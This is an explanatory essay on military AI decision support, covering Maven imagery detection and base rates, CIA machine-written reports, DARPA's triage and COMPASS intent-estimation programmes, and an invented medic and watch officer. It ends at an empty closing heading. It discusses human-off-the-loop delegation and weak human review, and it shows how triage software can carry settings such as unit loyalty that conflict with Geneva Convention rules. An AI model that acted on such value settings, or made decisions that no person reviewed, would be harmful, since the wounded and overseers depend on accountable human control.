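# Military AI in Intelligence Analysis and Battlefield Triage: Who Decides When a Machine Recommends

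## What a machine recommendation is, and who can accept or refuse it

Military decision-support systems are computer programs that give a soldier, an analyst or a commander information, a ranking or a recommendation, and leave the action to somebody else. Armed forces have had simple versions for decades. Newer ones use artificial intelligence, mostly models that have learned patterns from large amounts of data. Some pick out vehicles in satellite images or estimate what an adversary intends. Others rank wounded people for treatment. Officials usually describe the output as a recommendation and add that a person decides. That person's control over the decision can be strong or very weak, depending on what they get to see and what happens if they refuse the recommendation.

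Intelligence analysis and battlefield triage both often lack an agreed right answer against which to check the machine, or the person who overrules it. A hospital can compare a tumour-detection program's results with biopsies, but analysts have no comparable test for an adversary's intentions. Similarly, when two casualties need the same stretcher, nobody finds out how both would have fared under the other choice.

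The current American work goes back to three programmes. The Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, followed in 2018 with COMPASS, a programme to estimate an adversary's intent in the gray zone between ordinary peacetime competition and open war. It then announced In the Moment, a programme on algorithms that make triage decisions, in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022).

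### Two invented cases

A medic has one place left on an evacuation helicopter and two people who need it. One is a soldier from the medic's own unit with a shattered leg and a tourniquet that is holding. The other is a captured enemy fighter with a chest wound, whose breathing is getting worse. The captive's wound is more urgent. A tablet takes readings from sensors on both men and shows a ranked list.

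In a headquarters away from any fighting, a watch officer (the person on duty who reads incoming reports and decides whom to wake) opens a report that software wrote. According to the report, missile units across the border have left their garrison. It ends with a recommendation to fly a patrol near the border.

### How an intelligence assessment comes about

An intelligence assessment is a judgment about what is happening or is likely to happen, written for someone who may have to act on it. Textbooks describe five steps in producing one. A commander or minister asks a question. Collectors gather material from satellites, intercepted radio traffic and human sources. Technicians and linguists process this material by decrypting it, translating it and labelling images. Analysts compare the result with what they already know and reach a judgment. They then deliver it to the person who asked,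 whose next question usually restarts the process. In practice, offices move back and forth between these steps, and software can take over part of any of them.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence, requires analysts across American agencies to keep information, assumptions and judgments apart. In the watch officer's report, the information might be two satellite images, one showing launchers under their shelters and a later one without them. The assumption would be that the launchers drove away and are not in a nearby repair hall, and the judgment would be that the units have left garrison. Two images offer very little support for the further judgment that they left in order to fire. If the software combines all of this in one fluent paragraph, the officer cannot tell which part is weak.

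The directive also requires analysts to consider plausible alternatives. Missile units leave garrison for exercises, but also when they expect an attack and do not want to be in a known location. A patrol near the border looks prudent under some explanations, but provocative if the units left because they expect an attack.

For probability, analysts must choose their words from a fixed scale:

| Term | Permitted alternative | Probability |
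|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst's confidence in a judgment is separate from the likelihood of the event. It depends on how many sources there are, how good they are, and how well the analyst knows the subject. An analyst could think it likely that the launchers will move again within a week, and give the same percentage, whether the evidence was a dozen independent reports or one blurred image. To keep readers from confusing the two, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

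The confidence half of this scheme has never worked well. NIU, the US intelligence community's own university, attributes this to the directive, which did not define the confidence levels and so left each agency to define them in its own way. The 2015 text lists what confidence may rest on but does not specify where "moderate" ends and "high" begins. Software adds to the confusion because many image-recognition programs attach a score to each label, such as 0.87, that engineers call confidence. The score is usually closer to a likelihood, and often a poor one; a well-made decoy, for example, can get a high score.

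Better data would help with only some of these problems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. The distance a launcher can travel in three hours depends on roads and engine power, but CSET considers its commander's intentions irreducibly uncertain. Data about war are also scarce, and the adversary has every reason to corrupt them.

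The patrol is a recommendation, which makes it a different kind of output from everything above it in the report. American analysts may point out factors that bear on opportunities for action, but ODNI forbids them to shape an assessment to suit a policy. On an ordinary staff, planners would draw up the patrol as a course of action, one of several plans for the commander to choose from. Software that writes both the assessment and the recommendation combines these two jobs, so a mistake in the assessment passes into the recommendation without a second person having looked at it.

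### Triage, and why medics disagree

Triage means sorting casualties by the order in which they will receive treatment or evacuation when nobody can help all of them at once. Western armed forces have long taught four categories:

- Immediate: the casualty will die soon without treatment and has a fair chance with it.
- Delayed: the casualty needs surgery or other serious care but can wait some hours for it.
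- Minimal: the injuries are minor, and the casualty can often walk and help others.
- Expectant: the casualty will probably die even with the best care available on the spot.

The expectant category depends on available resources as well as on the wound. A man bleeding inside the abdomen may be immediate if surgeons are half an hour away and expectant if none can reach him before morning.

American practice has recently moved away from the four categories. *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines*, from CoTCCC, the committee that writes US battlefield first-aid guidance, now has responders make two passes. On the first, they identify the people who are dying now and treat what they can. On the second, they sort everyone into urgent, priority and routine, the categories that evacuation crews already use. The guideline puts expectant casualties under routine, although its accompanying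 notes still treat their care as a separate category. The routine label can therefore cover both a soldier with a sprained wrist and a soldier whom nobody expects to save. This works for a helicopter planner, since neither flies first, but anyone training software on those labels would have to separate the two groups again.

The committee changed its method because medics were ignoring the older tools. *Triage in Action* (Remley, Shackelford and colleagues, 2025) reviewed mass-casualty events and found that in 93% of them responders did not use the coloured tags and five-category algorithms, preferring a rough split such as urgent and not urgent. The review was part of the case for the new method, so its authors were not neutral, but 93% is high enough that the figure could be well overstated and the tools would still have gone unused in most events.

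Trained people assign the same casualty to different triage levels, even with a scale in hand and time to think. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, prehospital raters used a four-level civilian scale to assess thirty written cases. Nine cases were placed at all four levels, and only three were placed at the same level by everyone. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.602. Agreement fell below half in only three cases, so much of the spread probably came from a few raters who disagreed with the majority. Even so, merging the four levels into two, high and low, lowered alpha to 0.47.

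Those raters all read the same text. In the field, two medics who reach a casualty ten minutes apart may see different conditions and both be right.

Clinicians who assess a wound the same way can still disagree about triage. Physicians in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* named different criteria. Some used checklists and frailty scores, others considered the beds and staff available, and several relied on experience that they thought could not be fully quantified. Military medics also differ in what McVay, de Visser and colleagues call "attributes", meaning tendencies in how a person chooses. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, written for DARPA's In the Moment program, they measured four: how far medics favour people who bear no blame for the incident, how far they favour people from their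 own unit, how much weight they give to their own safety, and how readily they leave a patient to search for more. DARPA uses the word "difficult" only for decisions of this sort, on which trusted people disagree and no right answer exists.

Some physicians would not accept that unit loyalty belongs on such a list. Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger (2026), in *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*, interviewed 26 German doctors, 14 of them military, and all of them rejected social criteria for triage. The military doctors also described comradeship as a particular emotional strain, which is consistent with rejecting such criteria, since a doctor can follow the rule and still feel loyalty to comrades. Twenty-six interviews cannot establish what doctors in general do.

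The law on who should get the medic's helicopter place is much clearer than the psychology. Article 12 of the 1949 Geneva Convention I provides that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment", and it prohibits adverse distinctions by nationality. If a place on the helicopter counts as part of treatment, and it is hard to see why it would not, the captive should get it. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a preference for one's own side, but all the injuries in its example are comparable, so Article 12 does not settle the order.

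One counter-argument appeals to military necessity. According to *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war*, the rules of mass-casualty triage oblige caregivers to return their own soldiers to battle before they treat more critically wounded patients, whether compatriots or enemies. That argument does little for the soldier with the shattered leg, who will not be able to return to battle this week.

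### Support, decision and weapon

The tablet and the report are both decision-support systems as long as people make the choice. In the Moment uses the term "algorithmic decision-maker" for software that chooses among the options itself. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the trust the programme aims for as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to such software, which means handing it over without reviewing each choice. "Autonomous weapon" is a narrower term for a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets with no further action by an operator. Neither the tablet nor the report is a weapon. A bad ranking can lead to a death and a patrol can start a fight, but other people have to act first, and they could act differently.

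The same software can support a decision or make it, depending on how people use it. If the helicopter crew starts loading people in the order on the tablet without asking the medic, the tablet's order has become the decision.

A second set of terms describes where the person stands:

- Human in the loop: a person must approve each decision. Nobody boards until the medic taps a name.
- Human on the loop: a person supervises and can intervene. The list goes to the crew by itself, and the medic has a minute to stop it.
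- Human off the loop: no person takes part in the individual decision. The medic handed over the sorting before the first casualty arrived and learns the order afterwards.

The third position, often associated with weapons, also appears in medicine. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* presents the second phase of In the Moment, which began in April 2025, as a step towards "human-off-the-loop delegation". Kitware is a contractor describing its own project. In its 2022 announcement, DARPA did not use the phrase and planned the second phase around mass-casualty events.

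The three labels also leave out a good deal. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that as software does more of the filtering and ranking, the person who formally decides drifts into the role of a supervisor. With still more autonomy, human influence moves back to the people who designed and authorised the system. The essay contains no measurements, and how far people actually behave this way is an empirical question. But even without an experiment, it is clear that someone who approves every decision from a list of options drawn up by software is in the loop only when approving.

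### Where the deciding happens

It helps, then, to ask about each stage separately.

| Stage | The medic | The watch officer |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Engineers chose what the sensors measure. The medic chooses whom to fit with one first. | Commanders assigned the satellites earlier. Cloud and camouflage limit what the satellites pick up. |
| Display | Designers settled whether the screen shows the readings or only a rank, and whether it shows which side a casualty is on. | Software selects the images and the words of likelihood that reach the report. |
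| Ranking | A model orders the two men by criteria that somebody set beforehand. | Software puts the patrol first, and may list waiting for another satellite pass second or not at all. |
| Choice | The medic chooses, provided that the crew waits for the medic's word. | The officer can pass the recommendation on or hold it back. A commander with authority over the aircraft orders the patrol. |
| Reversal | The medic can change the order until take-off. After that the other man waits for the next flight. | The commander can recall the aircraft, but not what the adversary has already seen on radar. |

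A value judgment is most easily mistaken for a measurement at the ranking stage. *ALIGN (2025)* gives an example in which a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. The baseline software ranks the thief first for treatment, citing the severity of his injuries. When set to give high weight to "moral desert", it ranks the other person first, citing that person's greater moral merit. The casualties and their wounds are identical in both runs. A similar setting for unit loyalty would put the medic's comrade at the top of the list on the tablet, and the ranking would look just as clinical unless the designers had chosen to display the setting.

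Refusal also differs between the two cases. The watch officer can decline the patrol, wait, and ask for another image. The medic can't wait because the helicopter is leaving, so rejecting the tablet's order means putting the other man on board, on the medic's own judgment, in whatever time remains.

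## How machines turn images and reports into intelligence

The watch officer's report about the missile units started as two satellite images. Software turned the images into a sentence in several steps, and at each step it could omit a launcher or add one that did not exist.

NGA Maven, an American system that does this work, belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from imagery and maps. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up because drones and satellites were recording far more than its people could look at. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* dates the project's first operational use to early 2018 and says it later produced two sets of tools. Maven Smart System, under the Pentagon's data and AI office, shares military data of all kinds, while NGA Maven analyses imagery and video. In May 2025 the agency's then director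 reported 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*).

### One image, from the satellite to the reader

Collection managers first have to decide to point a satellite at the garrison. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned service that would continuously present them with options. If the satellite photographs a different valley that morning, no later step can make up for the missing images.

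The image then goes to a computer vision model, a program that has learned to recognise objects from examples that people marked by hand (data labelling). The model searches the new image for patches that resemble those examples. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth contrasted this task with face recognition at an airport, where the traveller steps up to the camera voluntarily and the face fills about 80% of the frame. The objects NGA looks for fill roughly two hundred-thousandths of a percent of the image, and often somebody is trying to hide them. Whitworth made that figure deliberately imprecise, but taken literally, it means a launcher would occupy about 200 pixels in an image of a billion.

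Detection means finding a patch of an image that stands out, and classification means working out what the patch shows, which might be a launcher, a fuel tanker or a mobile crane. The model scores each possible label, and the software drops any candidate that scores below a threshold someone has set, say 0.80. If a launcher under netting scores 0.78, the software drops it, and the people who read the report will not know that the software had detected it.

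Each surviving detection becomes a record with a type, a position, a time and a score. Software can compare records from different days. If the garrison usually shows six launchers and today shows none, a program can report that the launchers have left. NGA is building a second system, ASPEN, partly for this kind of warning work, and wants it to establish what is normal at known sites so that analysts can anticipate events. NGA also feeds Maven's detections into multiple other platforms, so the same detection could appear on a targeting screen and in a morning summary.

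An analyst can intervene at most of these points. Analysts shape the model beforehand by labeling its training data. Later they can ask for a lower threshold, open the image behind a detection and reject the detection, rewrite the sentence, or withhold the report. After dissemination they can still issue a correction, but it has to reach every platform that received the original.

Analysts don't have time to check every detection. Whitworth spoke of "millions of detects" a day. Checking just one million, at one minute each, would take more than 2,000 analysts a full eight-hour shift, and NGA has about 16,000 people across all jobs. The agency therefore uses AI to sift the detections as well, so analysts probably check only a selection that software has already made.

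### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose that a model scans 10,000 objects in the region around the garrison, and that 10 of them are launchers. The model finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Those sound like good rates. On average it will flag 9.5 launchers. It will also flag 1% of the 9,990 other objects, which is about 100. The share of alerts that are right is then:

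9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 0.087, or about 9%

The false alerts outnumber the true ones because launchers are so rare among the objects scanned. The share of objects that are launchers, called the base rate, is 0.1% here. If the same model scanned a depot where 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were launchers, it would produce 950 true alerts and 90 false ones, so 91% of its alerts would be right. A good result on test images full of launchers is therefore a poor guide to what share of alerts will be right over open country.

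A single accuracy figure can hide all of this. The model in the example classifies about 99% of the 10,000 objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

Raising the threshold removes false alerts but also makes the system miss some launchers. The second row of the table below repeats the example above. The other rows use invented rates to illustrate the usual trade-off.

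| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 9.9 | 0.1 | 500 | 2% |
| As in the example | 9.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Higher | 7 | 3 | 10 | 41% |
| Higher still | 4 | 6 | 1 | 80% |

The best row depends on the purpose. A team with an afternoon available can check 109 alerts and find nearly all the launchers. Someone choosing targets would want far fewer false alerts, since one of them may be a fuel tanker with a civilian driver. For strategic warning, the six launchers missed in the bottom row could be the important ones.

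The watch officer's report has the opposite problem, because it depends on launchers that the software did not find. At the "higher" setting, the software has a 30% chance of missing a launcher still parked under its shelter, and a comparison with the earlier image would then show it as gone. An office that raised the threshold to reduce false detections of launchers could therefore get more false reports of units leaving garrison.

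### What NGA has published about errors

None of these rates are Maven's. NGA says one of Maven's successes was improving its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". In making this claim, NGA gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and does not say which people it compared the models with or on what images.

The numbers in Whitworth's speech measure speed and scale. The delay in running the models had improved by 80% in a year. A targeting cell of 20 people at Fort Bragg had matched the performance of one that needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Some Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour. Whitworth said that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, and then that the best way to measure a year's progress is "how quickly you're running inference",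 which means running the model on new data. Speed is a strange measure of progress on that distinction, because the detector in the example could run ten times faster and 91% of its alerts would still be false.

The government probably has error rates internally. NGA accredits image-recognition models using set criteria and a "model card", normally a standard summary of a model's purpose and performance. By May 2025 it had accredited two models, one of which Maven uses. Whitworth announced this but did not give the score a model needs to pass.

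### The "machine-generated" label

In 2025 Whitworth announced that some NGA products now reach readers without anyone at the agency having handled them. The readers he had in mind included combatant commanders, the secretary of defense and the president. These products are labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 American intelligence organisations to use such a label routinely.

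According to Breaking Defense, the label contains a matrix that shows whether a machine handled the dissemination of the image or its "exploitation," the trade's word for interpreting it. If a machine only sent the image, an analyst may have looked at the garrison and concluded that the launchers had gone, but if a machine did the exploitation, perhaps nobody has looked. Software also fills in the label, using information about the particular product. NGA would not release an image of the template or its full text.

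Whitworth justified the label by saying that readers could weigh the risk and "possibly ask additional questions". That is an improvement over an unmarked report. But the label describes how NGA made the product, and readers also need to know how often products made that way are wrong. Questions may also be hard to answer. If the president's staff call to ask about the report's conclusion that the launchers have left, there may be no analyst who made that judgment, and someone will have to open the image for the first time.

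In the same talk, Whitworth said a person may still need to double-check the model in some situations, such as targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. He had used almost the same words at the Council on Foreign Relations to sum up NGA's entire mission, so read literally, the exception covers everything the agency does. But he said only "may", and he did not explain who decides when the check is necessary, so the remark commits NGA to very little.

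### When a language model writes the assessment

With text, an analyst might instead ask a language model a question, such as whether the missile units have left garrison. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Commonly, a search program first looks through the agency's files for relevant passages. It might find the Maven record, a summary of an intercepted phone call and a news story about fuel shortages. The model receives these with the question and writes a draft that cites a source for each claim. The analyst then checks and edits the draft and sends it for review.

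The search, like the image detector, has a cut-off. If it returns ten documents and the eleventh announces an annual exercise, the draft may leave out the most innocent explanation for the empty shelters. An analyst who searches separately or already knows about the exercise can catch the omission. This is harder for a later reviewer. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Suitor, a former targeting analyst, points out that whoever pasted material into the system knows what they left out, while the reviewer does not. He wants the work to carry a record of what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. Suitor's employer sells AI systems to intelligence agencies, so he has an interest in this remedy, but the gap he describes is plausible.

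Another weak point is how language models express likelihood. A model writes "likely" because the word fits the passages and the sentence so far, and there is no estimate behind it unless engineers have added a separate calculation. Human analysts often use the word without a calculation too, but a colleague can ask them for their reasons. A colleague can also ask the model, but its answer will be new text that may not match whatever led it to choose "likely".

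By 2024 the CIA was using OSIRIS, a tool in which a language model summarises large volumes of publicly available material (Aspen Institute, 2024). Many offices were more cautious. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from a think tank that favours faster adoption, criticises managers of analysts for banning generative AI or confining it to narrow tasks such as summarising documents.

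In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had produced its first AI-generated intelligence report. Accounts differ on how much the machine did by itself. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report written "without human involvement". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". Defense One (2026) reported only that the CIA had used AI to "generate" a report, which could also describe a draft that an analyst later corrected.

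These accounts leave out details needed to judge the achievement, such as the report's subject, who read it, and whether anyone checked it before it went out. "Report" can mean a routine summary of what one source provided or a finished assessment of what an adversary will do. Someone at the CIA presumably chose the question and the data, so "without human involvement" can at most describe the writing.

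Semafor reports that Ellis promised AI "co-workers" in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. They would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check drafts against the agency's standards and flag trends for analysts to investigate. Within a decade, according to Government Executive (2026), officers would manage teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), and the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

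Ellis said that the co-workers "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with the first task on the list. Key judgments are the conclusions at the top of an assessment and may be all that a busy reader reads. Deciding what they should be is most of the thinking. Software is better suited to comparing a draft with standards, within limits. A program can check that "likely" comes from the approved scale and that no sentence mixes likelihood with confidence. A draft could pass every such check and still be wrong, for example if all six launchers were in the repair hall.

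CIA director John Ratcliffe has defended adopting AI quickly, saying that the agency cannot "wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). He is right, but the agency still has to decide which risks to take first, since translating a newspaper and drafting a key judgment carry very different ones.

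### The argument inside the profession

Intelligence officers have been arguing about this in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, where two articles from September 2026 approach it differently.

In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, starts from the claim that intelligence has always been delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect the enemy's missiles in person, so they hand their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service, which collects and interprets information for them. The purpose is to reduce uncertainty and give them an advantage over competitors.

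If Martin is right about this, ministers already relied on work they could not check before AI. AI adds another step to the delegation, so that the minister relies on the service, the service on an analyst, and the analyst on a model. Trust in the people involved can rest on their training, their track record and the threat of losing their jobs. At least the last of these does not apply to a model, so trust in it depends more on its track record, and the public has not seen one for Maven.

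In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues that generative AI has increased the pressure for radical change in how agencies meet their customers' demands. The article proposes "software-defined intelligence" as a new way to think about all intelligence work, not just analysis. It divides the idea into six forms and calls for investments and policy changes to bring them about. Schlickenmaier believes that without change, the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice.

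The earlier *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), in the same journal, had moved partly in this direction, proposing a framework in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. That would be faster, but the old sequence had pauses between steps when a second person could read the draft before it went further.

In *Judgment Under Tempo*, published in the same journal, the naval intelligence analyst Edmondson worries about how speed affects analysts. Edmondson argues that digital platforms reward work that is quick and easy to read, and over time make it harder for analysts to seek deeper understanding or to hold back when the evidence is thin. Edmondson adds that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error, which makes the claim hard to test. If the claim is correct, an agency that counts only visible mistakes would conclude that nothing was wrong.

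The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes a way to keep the speed and recover some of the scrutiny. It observes that finished documents usually omit the alternatives an analyst considered and the doubts about each source. With AI tools, an analyst could record every step as it happens and pass on the whole searchable log. A log of the documents retrieved and the edits made would have helped the reviewer who could not see what was missing. The model's written explanations are a different kind of record, for the reason given above, and a log that mixed the two could look more trustworthy than it is.

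### How the output goes wrong

Old data can cause errors in both image and text analysis. A vision model trained on images of last decade's launchers may miss a new type with a different chassis. A language model may place a brigade at the base it occupied when the training text was written. It may also draft from a two-year-old report that a search returned, without showing the report's age. Retraining helps if it is quick. Whitworth described a field system called GAMBLER that lets troops train a model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months.

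Unfamiliar conditions are harder to plan for because they cause errors in clusters. Snow, smoke or a low sun can make a launcher look unlike anything in the training images. If the software missed each of six parked launchers 30% of the time, independently of the others, it would miss all six on fewer than one day in a thousand. But one snowfall covers every shelter in the garrison and could cause the software to miss all six at once. The adversary can also create such conditions deliberately with nets and decoys.

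Language models can also invent a source, or cite a real source for a claim it does not support. Giving the model retrieved documents makes invention less likely but does less to prevent misattribution, such as crediting a human informant with something that came from a news story. Intelligence readers often lack the clearance to see the original, so they have to trust that somebody else checked the citation. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, Ellis said that CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them.

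The last failure can happen even when every system works as designed. Suppose Maven flags a launcher on a forest road. The detection goes to a targeting platform and to a regional headquarters, which mentions it in its daily summary. A language model later retrieves the summary and the targeting record and writes that two reports place a launcher on the road, although both come from the same detection.

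In the base-rate example, the detector flags 95% of launchers and 1% of other objects, so an alert multiplies the odds that an object is a launcher by 95. Those odds start at 10 to 9,990, or about 1 to 1,000. One alert raises them to roughly 1 to 10.5, which is the 9% chance from before. If a second sensor has the same error rates, makes its mistakes independently and flags the same object, the odds rise by another factor of 95 to about 9 to 1, or a 90% chance that the object is a launcher.

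If the second report is the first detection arriving by another route, the chance stays at 9%. If two different models analyze the same image, the chance is somewhere in between, since one good decoy might fool both. All three cases could appear on the watch officer's screen as two matching reports. To tell them apart, the officer would have to trace each report back to the image it came from, which is possible only if every system along the way has kept the link.

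## How software estimates an adversary's intent and recommends a response

Suppose the watch officer has traced both reports to their source images and accepts that the launchers are gone. Whether a patrol makes sense depends on why they left, which no image shows. DARPA started a programme called COMPASS in 2018 to try to build software that would work out the reason and then suggest a response.

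According to DARPA's *Making Gray-Zone Activity more Black and White* (2018), ordinary analysis struggles in the gray zone because the signals are often too weak to support a conclusion and the adversary may have planted them. DARPA therefore wanted software that would not only sort incoming reports but also identify "stimuli", actions American forces could take to provoke the reactions that would reveal the most about an adversary's intentions.

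### The three parts of COMPASS

DARPA divided the work into three technical areas, which Roff (2018) described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists soon after the programme began. The first was software to infer an actor's intent, including its goals and preferred strategies. The missile units, for example, might be preparing an attack, exercising, or leaving a known location.

The second area was software to estimate who takes part in the adversary's campaign, when they act, and which steps depend on others. If the units are preparing an attack, fuel and reload vehicles probably have to reach them first, so software could watch for those vehicles.

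The third area combined the other two in one interface for the commander's staff. The interface would recommend "probing actions", follow the adversary's progress in real time and offer courses of action. The patrol in the watch officer's report is the kind of action it would recommend, and could be a probe, a response or both.

Fotis Barlos, who managed the programme, described the method as repeated game theory. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The software would work through what the adversary might do after each American move. This requires a description of what the adversary cares about, and producing one was much of the purpose of the first technical area. In practice the software would have to assume a goal, predict behaviour from it, compare the prediction with events, and revise the assumption.

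### The patrol as a probe

The earlier calculation of how many launcher alerts are right used Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. The same rule works for intent. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers and is not DARPA's code.

Before the patrol, the officer puts the chance that the units are preparing an attack at 10%. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that otherwise they are exercising. After a patrol, the units disperse to separate positions with probability 0.8 if they are preparing an attack and 0.2 if they are exercising. If they disperse, the new estimate is:

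P(attack | dispersal) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

As with the alerts, the denominator covers both explanations. The estimate has tripled to 31%, but an exercise is still more than twice as likely as an attack. On the scale American analysts use, that moves the judgment from "very unlikely" to "unlikely". If the units stay together instead, the estimate falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 3%.

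To choose between probes, software can calculate how much each one should reduce uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 when the answer is certain:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information gain is the entropy before the probe minus the average entropy after it, with each reaction weighted by its probability:

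H(0.10) − [0.26 × H(0.31) + 0.74 × H(0.03)] ≈ 0.469 − 0.364 = 0.105 bits

All of this gain comes from the case where the units stay together. If they disperse, the officer is less certain than before, because 31% is closer to an even chance than 10% is.

The officer could also wait for the next satellite pass and look for reload vehicles near the launchers. If these vehicles would appear with probability 0.7 before an attack and 0.2 during an exercise, waiting would gain about 0.07 bits of information. A program that ranked options by information alone would put the patrol first because it gains about 0.03 bits more, even though waiting sends nobody near the border.

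DARPA promised to show the advantages and drawbacks of each course of action, so the recommendations of a finished COMPASS would presumably have been based on more than information. But somebody would then have had to decide how much risk of a border clash to accept for 0.03 bits of information, which is a value judgment, like the unit-loyalty setting on the medic's tablet.

A probe can also change the estimate without changing the decision. If the commander would raise the alert level only above 50%, estimates of 31% and 3% lead to the same choice, so the patrol is not worth flying for the information alone.

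### How the adversary can defeat the calculation

The calculation depends on the gap between 0.8 and 0.2. An adversary that knows American forces watch for dispersal can order its units to disperse after every patrol, whatever they are doing. Dispersal is then no longer evidence of intent, so the correct estimate stays at 10% and the information gain falls to zero.

But if the software still uses the old probabilities, its estimate will rise from 10% to 31% after the first dispersal and, if it counts a second one as fresh evidence, to 64%. An adversary who is preparing an attack can lower the estimate to 3% by keeping the units together.

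The patrol may also change what the adversary intends. Suppose it alarms the commander of the exercising units, who responds in one case in ten by preparing an attack. The chance of attack preparation is then 19% before any units disperse. If the newly alarmed units are as likely to disperse as units that had already planned an attack, dispersal raises that chance to 48%, and the patrol caused nearly half of the attack preparations that make up this 48%. Software that treats intentions as fixed would still show 31%.

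Repeated game theory is meant to deal with such reactions, and a better model could include the alarm. But its designers would first have to think of including it, and they would need some basis for the one-in-ten figure.

### Roff's objections

Roff wrote before anyone had a working version of COMPASS, so she criticised its assumptions rather than its performance. DARPA treated all actors as rational, which she took to mean that they act to maximise what they value, and it excluded theories about "human judgment, irrationality, biases". Game theorists often use models of people with limited information and limited reasoning, and Roff warned that leaving these out could cause the system to miss novel strategies.

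Software that assumes an adversary is rational in this sense can still model a leader with strange goals, such as one who values prestige above soldiers' lives. A defender could add that a firm prediction is useful because it makes a surprising move stand out. Neither point helps when a tired officer misreads an order and disperses the launchers for a reason that is not on the software's list.

Roff also doubted that a computer could do the calculations fast enough to be useful. Ten actors with five possible moves a day can combine their moves in nearly ten million ways on the first day, and in about 10⁷⁰ ways over ten days. The designers could simplify the problem, but she thought the answers might then be of little use to commanders. Planning programs don't examine every combination, however. Like chess programs, they drop unpromising sequences of moves early and often still find good ones.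 But chess has fixed rules and a visible board, and an adversary may choose one of the dropped sequences precisely because it looks unpromising.

Roff's objection about data had two parts. DARPA wanted natural-language text, particularly in English, and she pointed out that people on social media do not write standard English and that other languages need cultural context. Machine translation has improved enough since 2018 to weaken this part. Her second point, that data help only if the model of how the variables relate is right, is harder to answer. She cited COMPAS, an unrelated program for predicting which offenders will reoffend, which critics accused of falsely flagging African-American defendants at twice the rate of white ones. In the patrol example, the 0.8 and 0.2 are doubtful because no commander has records of a hundred earlier patrols that include the adversary's true intentions.

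The best defence of COMPASS against the charge of biased models is probably that analysts without software make similar guesses in their heads. With software, somebody has to write the guesses down, so colleagues can dispute them if they are able to see them.

Roff expected COMPASS to use commercial cloud computing, possibly under a ten-year, $10 billion Pentagon contract for which Amazon, Google and Microsoft were competing. She worried about privacy and surveillance if large commercial hosts, which hold a great deal of social-media information, also handled classified military data. Separate servers and strict contracts could limit what the companies see, but they would do little for people living in the gray zone, whose data COMPASS would still collect.

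Roff's last concern was that a commander facing opaque software and huge amounts of data might have little ability to "resolve ambiguity", which DARPA accepted humans would sometimes have to do. DARPA could point to the prototype it later built, which according to DARPA (2020) displayed the evidence and analysis behind each hypothesis. That is the right kind of display, but officers might not use it to reject a wrong hypothesis. DARPA had a chance to test whether they would.

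### The trial in Hawaii and the later programmes

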